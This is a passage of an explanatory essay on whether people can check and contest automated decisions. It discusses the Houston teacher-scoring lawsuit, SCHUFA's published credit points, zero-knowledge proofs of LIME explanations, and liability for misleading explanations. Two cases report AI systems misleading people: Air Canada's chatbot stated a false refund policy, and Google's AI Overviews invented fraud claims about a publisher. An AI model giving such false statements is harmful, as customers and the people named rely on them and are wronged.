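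They also want people to be able to submit relevant facts that the model did not consider, see the data it used, and query it with a limited number of alternative inputs. They think the GDPR arguably gives people rights to this evidence already. They acknowledge that providing it could be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but question whether an organisation should automate decisions if it can't support people who challenge them.

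The queries are mainly meant to let people show that an error in their data changed the result. They would also let the applicant check the reason given in her rejection email. With access to the September model, she could add project management experience to her CV, see her score rise by only one point, to 65, and know that the employer had given her the wrong reason.

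## Explanations that the recipient can check

Few employers will let an applicant query the software that rejected her, but people can check a result in other ways. A company can publish a model simple enough to work through by hand, or keep the model secret and supply a mathematical proof of how it computed an explanation. A court can also stop a public body from acting on a result that the person affected cannot check, as teachers in Houston asked one to do.

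### A score that teachers could not reproduce

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District (HISD) rated its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. Roughly speaking, the program compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers whose resulting index was below −2 got the lowest of five ratings.

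In 2012, HISD made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and several teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained its ruling in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and courts count a teacher's contract as property under this rule. Earlier rulings required a school district to give a teacher the reason for her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error in it. Houston's teachers could not check their scores for errors. SAS treated its scoring algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to, and it conceded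 that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whose employer dismissed them for drug use. The laboratory's tests were the only meaningful evidence, and the urine samples no longer existed. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. HISD had similarly given teachers a general description of EVAAS and a list of the pupils who counted towards their scores, but the judge held that this was not enough.

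A teacher could not have found every error even with full information about her own class. Suppose her pupils progressed 2.98 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 1.5. Her index is −2.98 / 1.5 = −1.99, which puts her in the second-lowest group. If mistakes in other pupils' records raise the state average by 0.03 points, her index falls to −3.01 / 1.5 = −2.01, which puts her in the lowest group. Checking her own pupils' records would not reveal those mistakes.

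HISD had also told teachers that it would not recalculate individual scores. The judge described the scoring system as having a "house-of-cards fragility" because, to correct one score, HISD would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

HISD argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep them, but wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

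### What the Houston case left open

The judge only refused to give HISD judgment without a trial, and the parties settled before one took place, so he never made a final ruling that HISD had violated the teachers' rights. His reasoning also rests on constitutional limits on government, so it would not directly help someone scored by a private employer.

The judge defined accuracy narrowly, counting a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right data, with working software. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only that a policy be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and the judge held that this allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The judge also rejected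 claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

In October 2017, HISD agreed not to dismiss a teacher on the basis of value-added scores (the general name for such scores) while the teacher could not "independently test or challenge the score", according to a union press release reposted by Ravitch (2017). The national teachers' union AFT reported that the district also agreed to set up a panel of managers and teachers to discuss its appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

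American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) describes this as an agreement to stop using the system, but the quoted term is narrower. It covers only dismissals, and HISD could have gone back to using such scores if teachers had gained a way to test them. The word "challenge" is also open to dispute, because a district might argue that a hearing lets a teacher challenge a score she cannot reproduce. HISD had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The term protected teachers from being dismissed over scores they could not check, but they still had no way to check them.

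### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau whose scores were at issue in the CJEU's 2023 judgment on when a score counts as a decision, has now published a scoring formula. Its older scores were as opaque as Houston's. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who asked for his data in 2023 and received a table of percentages. The stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for inquiries the same bank made at different times, and SCHUFA's letter did not explain the difference.

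ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four disputes about these older scores back to a court in Dresden in October 2026. According to Pfitzer, the judges required comprehensible explanations. They also made it easier to show that a score had led to a refusal, by accepting the short time between SCHUFA sending the score and the refusal as evidence. Austria's highest administrative court had been much stricter on that point four months earlier.

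SCHUFA introduced its new credit score on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 (Logan, *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*). Each criterion gives a number of points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

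Suppose a 24-year-old has always paid her bills. Eight months ago she moved to another city for work. Since then she has opened an account at a cheaper bank while keeping her old one, and two online shops have checked her credit in different months. The table uses the ranges that *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists for the twelve criteria, and the points that SCHUFA assigns to each situation.

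| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Four years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
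| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Property loan, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **680** |

She can now work out any counterfactual. If she had stayed at her old address, where she had lived for ten years, she would get 63 points for that criterion instead of 6. If she had not opened the second account, she would get 117 instead of 82. She would score 772 with both changes, four points short of the "outstanding" band, which starts at 776 according to Expatica. A default settled two years ago would have lowered her score by 112 points, because SCHUFA gives 152 points in that case. SCHUFA calculates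 no score while a default is still open.

The table also helps her find wrong data. If SCHUFA had recorded her as living at her address for eight months instead of ten years, she could trace the missing 57 points to a single line. She would need to know the detailed rules, though. SCHUFA keeps people in the lower category for an extra 30 days after their first year at an address, so someone who recalculated their score the day after the anniversary would get a slightly different total from SCHUFA's and might suspect a mistake.

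Anyone can test some of SCHUFA's more general claims in the same way. SCHUFA states that inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the older score for banks. The two inquiry criteria are worth up to 117 + 99 = 216 points out of 999, or about 22%, so the 20% figure is roughly right. Readers cannot check the 40% figure this way because the published table does not cover the older score.

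### What people still cannot check about the score

A borrower may recompute her score correctly and then find that the lender used a different one. Jäger reports that SCHUFA expected about a quarter of its business customers to use the new score at first and half by the end of 2026, and that banks will not apply it until 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that this leaves people unsure which score a company has used. The employer that checked its rejection email against the November version of its software had the same problem. Some banks also apply their own criteria, such as income and spending, which SCHUFA's table does not include.

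vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. The federation chose striking cases, so they do not show how common the problems are. Many people wanted to know why their rating had fallen when their finances had not changed. A published table can explain why someone now has 680 points, but it cannot explain a fall from an older score that used a secret method. When one man asked specific questions about the calculation, he received only a general description.

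Others understood the criteria and objected to them. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts scored 695. He could reproduce his score exactly from the table, but the table has no line for savings, which he considered the most important fact. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated ordinary features of being young as risks. Someone else asked what their flat had to do with their finances.

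SCHUFA answers, without giving figures, that people who have lived at an address only briefly are statistically more likely to have trouble paying. A borrower can therefore confirm that she received 6 points for her address, but not that eight months there should earn 6 points and 20 years should earn 94. SCHUFA disputes the claim that young people do badly overall, and told Jäger that two-thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds have a "good" or "outstanding" score.

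Publishing the points may also change how people behave. Some changes, such as settling debts promptly, also benefit lenders. But vzbv heard from people who felt they had to avoid switching to a cheaper bank or phone provider to protect their scores. The 24-year-old in the example lost 35 points for opening an account that saved her money.

Wrong data can be hard to correct even when the person knows what is wrong. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA had recorded his length of residence incorrectly. SCHUFA offered to change the record only if he paid for an official certificate of his address, and it did not tell him where the wrong information had come from.

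A new German rule on scoring may force SCHUFA to remove this criterion, which is worth up to 94 points. The rule, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected that the draft banned address data without exception, and Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists address data among the information that scores may no longer include. SCHUFA could argue that the ban does not cover time at an address, because that is not the same as the address itself.

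Germany's data protection authorities concluded in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026) that § 37a BDSG applies directly only to automated decisions. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to justify other scoring should still consider the reasons for the section's restrictions when it weighs those interests against those of the person scored.

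The October judgments still matter because many lenders continue to use older scores. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org, warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing its old model.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin wants organisations to use models like SCHUFA's table instead of building complicated ones and explaining them afterwards. Like the model, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong, and people can't tell when to believe it. In a points table, the calculation that produces the score is also the explanation, so there is nothing separate to verify.

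Being able to check a table helps a borrower little if the table predicts defaults much worse than a complicated model, since lenders would then refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin expects little loss of accuracy when the data are meaningful facts, because such data rarely contain enough information to single out one best model. Many models therefore predict about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple.

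Her best-known example is a short set of rules for predicting whether someone will be re-arrested within two years. It predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, despite using far fewer inputs. A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule applies only to men, for example, though a defendant can see this and object to it.

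The evidence is weaker for other kinds of data. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing alone, so nobody can write a short table of points for pixels. Even with simple data, a readable model can be less accurate. At Babic and Cohen's imaginary law school, the readable model made three more errors than the neural network, but all 150 applicants could have checked the decisions on their applications.

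SCHUFA's change offers some indirect evidence from a large business. Its customers pay for predictions of who will default, so it had a reason not to replace its old score with a much worse one. This doesn't show that the new score is as good, which would be fairly tested by calculating both scores for the same borrowers and comparing them with who later defaulted. Banks' slow switch to the new score doesn't settle the matter either, because a bank may delay just to avoid the cost of changing its systems.

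SCHUFA's decision weakens one commercial argument for secrecy. Rudin notes that companies can profit from a model because nobody else knows how it works. SCHUFA has published its table of points and can still sell scores, since a competitor with the same table would not have its data on 68 million people. A company whose main asset is its formula would lose more by publishing it.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

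*ExpProof* (Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a company to prove where an explanation came from while keeping its model confidential. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and he doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. A guesser would be right half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million attempts. The man becomes convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

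Applied to a loan refusal, the method has four steps:

1. The bank commits to a model. It puts the model's internal numbers and a random secret number through a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and publishes the short code that comes out. The code does not reveal the model, but the bank cannot later substitute another model without the code failing to match.
2. The bank computes the explanation by a stated method. *ExpProof* uses versions of LIME, which creates variations on the applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results.
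3. The bank generates a proof that it knows a model matching the published code, and that the stated method, applied to that model and this applicant's data, gives this explanation.
4. The applicant, or software acting for her, checks the proof against the published code, her data and the explanation. She never needs access to the model.

LIME gives the greatest influence to variations that are closest to the applicant. If *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a variation *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple formula's output and *w*(*z*) is larger for closer variations, then LIME looks for the formula that minimises

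the sum of *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

over all the variations. The bank then reports the inputs with the most weight in that formula. *ExpProof* adapts this calculation to make it cheaper to prove, and demonstrates the protocol on neural networks and random forests, which are far harder to read than a points table. Other researchers had already used zero-knowledge proofs to verify the predictions, accuracy and fairness of confidential models. *ExpProof* presents itself as the first work to extend them to explanations.

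### A correct proof of a misleading explanation

The proof establishes only that the bank ran LIME correctly. LIME's explanations can still be unfaithful to the model, and Sovrano and colleagues scored its faithfulness at only 0.40 out of 1.

Suppose a model gives an applicant 60 points but subtracts 40 if she uses more than 80% of her credit limit, and the pass mark is 50. She uses 90%, so she scores 20 and the bank refuses her. She would have passed at 80%. A simplified version of LIME, which varies only her credit use and counts every variation equally, can give very different explanations of the refusal.

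| Credit use in the variations | Model's scores | Change in score per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 90%, 95% | 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 60, 60, 20, 20 | −1.6 |

With the narrow range, LIME attributes no effect to credit use, although it was the reason for the refusal. With the wide range, LIME correctly identifies credit use, but the straight line implies that she must reduce it to about 71% to gain the 30 points she needs. The bank could produce a valid proof for either explanation.

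If the bank could choose the range, or the random numbers that generate the variations, after seeing the results, it could pick ones that hid the reason and still prove that it had done the calculation correctly. Fixing the method, settings and seeds in advance, as Hinns and colleagues propose, would therefore be just as necessary with a cryptographic proof as without one.

The bank should also prove that the committed model refused this applicant, because if it proves only the explanation, it might have used another model to make the decision. All applicants would need to see the same published code, since otherwise the bank could use a different model for each explanation. Even a valid proof wouldn't reveal that the bank had started with a wrongly recorded credit limit.

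Most applicants could not follow the mathematics and would have to rely on software that someone else had written. This is easier to arrange than access to a secret model, since anyone may inspect the software and a consumer organisation could run it for them. But most applicants still could not do the check by hand, as they could if it only required adding up twelve numbers.

A proof of this kind could have answered part of the Houston teachers' complaint. SAS could have committed to its program and proved that it had calculated each score correctly, without showing anyone the code. To deal with mistakes in other pupils' records, the state could have digitally signed the test results, and SAS could have proved that it used only signed results. But a wrong result that the state had signed would still have gone unnoticed. A court would also have had to decide whether checking a company's proof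 is enough when the law entitles people to carry out a test of their own.

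## Who is liable for a misleading explanation

The loan applicant who received the job letter believed it. She stayed with her employer for two more years and turned down a job that paid £5,000 a year more, which lost her £10,000 in wages. Nobody had told her that her credit use mattered, so she was still using 90% of her limit when she applied again, and the lender refused her for that reason.

### Two separate harms

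The lender's decision harmed her by denying her a loan, but the lender was probably entitled to refuse, since the law seldom obliges anyone to lend and she had scored 30 points below the pass mark. The explanation harmed her further because it led her to give up a better job and distracted her from paying off her card, which might have got her the loan within months. In other cases, a false reason may lead someone to miss the deadline for an appeal or overlook an error in their data. If a lender refuses a woman because of her sex but cites her short employment, she may never learn that she could have sued for discrimination.

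The lender can argue that it would have refused her the loan whatever the letter said. That is a good defence to a claim for the loan, but not to a claim for the wages.

Her loss also depends on what the lender is assumed to have done instead of sending the job letter. If it had given no reason, she would have taken the better job but might never have found out how to get the loan. If it had sent the credit-use letter, she would have taken the job and might also have borrowed a year or more sooner. Damages for a false statement normally aim to put her in the position she would have been in without the statement, so they cover only the lost wages. A law that entitles her to accurate reasons gives her an argument for recovering the loss from borrowing later as well.

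### Why causation is hard to prove

The loan applicant must show that the letter explaining her refusal was false, that she relied on it and that this caused her loss. The lender holds the evidence about the letter, if it kept the old model. A second refusal from a newer model proves little about the letter.

She may have no evidence that she relied on the letter unless she told the other employer why she was turning the job down. The lender can suggest that she stayed for the short commute. It can also argue that someone who has used 90% of her limit for years would not have got down to 60%, even with an accurate letter. A court can order the lender to rerun its model, but that would not show what she would have done over those two years if the letter had been accurate.

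Incomplete reasons are even harder to challenge. Suppose a lender names a late payment and some recent inquiries but leaves out a wrongly recorded credit balance. The lender could say that both its reasons were true, and the applicant would have to show that the omission made the notice misleading.

### What the lender might owe her

In the United States, she could sue under ECOA without proving that the lender was careless. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691e. Civil liability* makes a lender that violates ECOA liable for the applicant's actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a lender sent false reasons to 10,000 people, each could receive at most $50 in punitive damages. Applicants can also recover legal costs, which matters when the loss is small.

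The lender has two defences based on how it produced the letter. One protects a lender that followed an official interpretation in good faith. The other, in Regulation B, excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. A lender that regularly tests the reasons it gives is in a much better position to use this defence than one that has never tested them.

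In the EU, Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Under the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case, a false account of an automated decision is such a breach. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If a credit bureau and a lender are both responsible for damage from the same processing, the person can claim the full amount from either. But the CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough for compensation, so an applicant would still have to prove that the false account caused her damage.

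Where no such statute applies, she could claim negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that people reasonably rely on.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this claim to a chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time, but Air Canada refused a refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

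Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

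The case concerned a false statement about a refund policy, not the reasons for a decision. The table applies the five elements of the claim to both people.

| Element | Moffatt | The loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service | The lender may say it owed her none, because it turned her down |
| The statement was false or misleading | Air Canada's own webpage contradicted it | Someone has to test the model |
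| The company was careless | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | The lender sent the reason without testing it |
| Reliance was reasonable | Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another | She had no other source |
| Reliance caused a loss | The extra cost of the tickets | The wages she gave up |

The applicant has a stronger case than Moffatt on reliance, since there was no second page for her to read, but a weaker one on falsity. Moffatt needed only a screenshot to show that the chatbot was wrong, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that its words were misleading.

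The Civil Resolution Tribunal's treatment of missing evidence could also help her. Air Canada never showed what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, and accepted the $380 each way that Moffatt had been quoted by telephone. If a lender fails, without a good reason, to produce its old model, a court might likewise assume that the model would not have helped the lender's case. That would go further than the tribunal did, because it used the assumption only to calculate damages.

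Other courts don't have to follow the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149. Hedley (2024), in an email to an academic discussion list, described it as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis.

### Google's AI Overviews

A German court has since examined the same problem in more depth. Google's search engine shows AI Overviews, summaries generated by a language model, along with its usual links. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing group together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered yes and described subscription traps and bills for services nobody had ordered. The first source it listed was a law firm's article about other companies, which did not mention the publishers.

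The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and a similar overview appeared eight days later. On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction banning Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that the overview only passed on other people's content, so Google, like the operator of an ordinary search engine, should have to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google controlled the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the source pages but failed to do so even after the complaint.

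Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I held that people are not normally excused from liability for a false statement just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

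In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, Boyd (2026) says Google relied on a printed warning that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check. The court, however, found nothing in these overviews to suggest they might be unreliable. It therefore rejected an appeal to what users generally know, and did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have helped Google. Boyd thinks such a warning should not help. If a friend gives you wrong directions, he is still responsible even if he mentioned that nobody is perfect.

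A lender that printed "automated reasons may contain errors" at the foot of its letters would have an even weaker excuse than Google, because the applicant has no links to follow. A more specific statement, that nobody has tested whether this reason affected the decision, might be a better excuse. It changes what the lender is claiming, so the applicant would have less reason to base two years of plans on it. But a US lender that wrote this would cast doubt on whether it had met its duty to give accurate reasons.

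The ruling helps recipients mainly by treating generated text as the company's own statement. By the same logic, a bank could not blame a language model for the reasons in its letter. Otherwise, the ruling is of limited use to the applicant. The publishers were protecting their reputations, and a false letter sent only to her does not damage hers. They also won no damages, only an order to stop, for which German law does not require fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google was planning to appeal, according to Boyd, and it maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

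### Developers and suppliers of explanation tools

Neither the Google case nor the Air Canada case shows what happens when a separate developer supplies the software. Google built the model it offered to the public, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal where its chatbot came from. The loan applicant has no contract with the developer, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses against a company that had no dealings with the claimant. The developer could also argue that the lender set the cut-off, wrote the letter and should have tested the software.

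The lender has a better claim, for breach of contract, against a developer or a separate supplier whose explanation tool gave false reasons. FinRegLab found that some commercial tools did no better than picking features at random, so a lender might have good evidence. The supplier could point to a clause limiting its liability, or show that its tool found the right factor but the lender's staff chose a different one, as Massachusetts alleged Earnest's staff did.

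People who suffer physical harm will have a stronger claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

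Suppose a hospital buys the pneumonia model that relied on the X-ray machine's label. Its explanation points to the lung instead, the doctor trusts it, and a patient with heart failure gets the wrong treatment. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. The patient could argue that the explanation was meant to help the doctor catch mistakes but hid one.

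The directive makes this easier to prove in several steps:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the explanations, with measures to protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the developer does disclose it, but the technology is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty, she need only show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes it. The same rule applies to the link between the defect and her injury.
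4. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Rules like these would have helped CK greatly. They also give developers a reason to keep old versions and test results, because missing evidence can count against them.

The developer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the doctor's mistake, or exclude it by contract. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult here because covering the label and running the model again would have revealed the defect. If another company supplied the explanation tool as a component, the patient can sue both. The supplier would defend itself by arguing that the fault lay in the developer's design or instructions.

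The patient may not need to separate the harm caused by the prediction from the harm caused by the explanation if both belong to the same product. She does need to separate them if she sues only the supplier of the explanation tool, who can reply that the doctor would have followed the wrong prediction anyway.

The directive does not help the loan applicant, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It covers lost wages only if they result from one of these harms, so a person can claim wages lost because of a broken arm but not because of a false letter. It does not cover a missed loan, a lost job or discrimination.

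The proposed AI Liability Directive might have filled this gap. According to De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, it would have presumed that organisations using AI were at fault for a broad range of damage, but the EU withdrew it. The AI Act does not replace it. As LG München I observed, the Act lets people complain to a regulator and leaves their other remedies unchanged. The applicant is left with Article 82 and the law of the country she lives in.

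### The professional and the auditor

The patient could also sue the doctor or the hospital for professional negligence. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis. The doctor can say that she could not query the model and that most of her colleagues would also have believed the explanation. The clinical trials partly support her, since explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice a biased model. Her defence is weaker if an examination she skipped would have revealed the heart failure. A loan officer who passes on a false reason has no equivalent examination to carry out, and the applicant would normally sue the lender instead.

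An auditor that approved the explanations would usually argue that it worked for the company and owed the applicant no duty. The House of Lords accepted a similar argument in 1990, holding that a company's financial auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on its accounts. The company could sue the auditor for careless work, but missing a false explanation does not prove carelessness, since a careful check of a small sample can easily miss one. To hold auditors responsible, a contract or regulation would have to specify how many cases they must test and with what access.

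### Public officials who rely on a tool

Public bodies in Britain must also take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer the legal question before them. The House of Lords held this in 1976, in a dispute about grammar schools in Tameside. The education secretary had ordered the local council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools, because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time. He knew that teachers were refusing to cooperate but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

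Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to AI. An official who relies heavily on a system's recommendation should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as investigating the facts of the case. The argument matters most when a human makes the final decision. Since February 2026, UK law has given people specific safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, including rights to information and to contest the result. Those safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved.

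Suppose a council officer refuses someone housing support because a tool rates her as low priority and gives "stable family network" as the reason. If the officer would have questioned the rating without that reason, the applicant seems to have needed to know whether it was true. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* gives a related warning that councils may struggle to defend decisions if they can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of the inputs.

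A court will find a breach of this duty only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Showing that further inquiries would have been sensible isn't enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more irrational it is for the authority to know nothing about the tool's reliability. A successful claimant would usually get a fresh decision rather than compensation.

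Private companies in Britain cannot blame the technology either. In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, secured changes to data practices from ten AI developers and turned its attention to AI agents. ICO official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes this as a warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when AI acts autonomously. The statement concerns data protection in general, not false explanations, and leaves open which company is responsible when several are involved. The ICO asked for evidence on that question by 20 November, to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms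 until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### Should the developer or the user pay?

The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot risks. The committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for it.

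De Chiara and colleagues use an economic model to work out who should be liable. In the model, an expert such as a surgeon chooses between a safe option and a risky operation that harms unsuitable patients. She can first buy a recommendation from an AI system, which is correct when the system is reliable and right only half the time when it hallucinates. She can verify the recommendation at a small cost, which exposes some of the hallucinations. The developer can spend money on making the system more reliable, but the expert can't see whether it has.

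One of the paper's examples sets her benefit from each operation at 4, the harm to an unsuitable patient at 20 and her loss of reputation at 4. Verification costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations, and 30% of patients are unsuitable. If the system is reliable half the time, it recommends operating on 600 patients out of 1,000. The remaining figures are in the table.

| | She does not verify | She verifies |
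|---|---|---|
| Operations | 600 | 400 |
| Patients harmed | 75 | 15 |
| Her benefit from operating | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Cost of verifying | 0 | 120 |
| Loss of reputation | 300 | 60 |
| Compensation to patients | 1,500 | 300 |
| **Her net gain if she pays the compensation** | **600** | **1,120** |
| **Her net gain if the developer pays it** | **2,100** | **1,420** |

If the user pays the compensation, she gains more by verifying, and 60 fewer patients come to harm. If the developer pays, she gains more by trusting the system. But when the user pays, the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it bears none of the cost of errors and can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see.

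De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should be liable only where liability leads her to verify and verification is worth its cost. With the figures above, she would verify if the system were reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range she would ignore the system, and above it she would follow the system without verifying. It becomes better to make the developer liable slightly before the system is reliable enough for her to stop verifying, so the best rule can change as the technology improves.

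An expert who cares a great deal about her reputation may verify the system even if the developer pays, or avoid it altogether because she knows she won't bother to verify it. Better verification can also backfire, since a developer that expects users to catch its mistakes may spend less on preventing them.

A compromise would make the developer pay only if the user had verified the recommendation. This encourages verification, sometimes more than is worthwhile, but the user would have to prove in court that she verified the recommendation and, in some cases, what she found. Splitting the compensation gives each side part of the incentive it needs.

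The model is purely theoretical. It assumes a single developer and parties who can afford to pay, and it covers false recommendations, not false explanations. But a plausible false explanation could make hallucinations harder to catch. In the example, verification that caught fewer than 15% of them would not be worth its cost, even to a surgeon who had to pay the compensation. Making users liable therefore works only if they have a practical way to find errors. The lender in the loan example could have tested its letter with one query, so it is the natural party to pay. A hospital that sees only one output at a time has a much better argument for making the developer pay.

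The model also gives a reason to publish test results. If everyone could see how accurate a system was, the developer could charge more for a more accurate one. De Chiara and colleagues show that making the user liable would then produce the right amount of verification and the right investment in accuracy.

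## What is owed to the person who receives an explanation

The law may not compensate the loan applicant for the wages she lost by believing the job letter. Even in a country with no law on explanations, she could still say that the lender wronged her, either because the letter ruined her plans or because the lender told her something it had no grounds to believe. If the lender had guessed the reasons for its decision correctly, only the second complaint would remain.

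### Why people need true reasons

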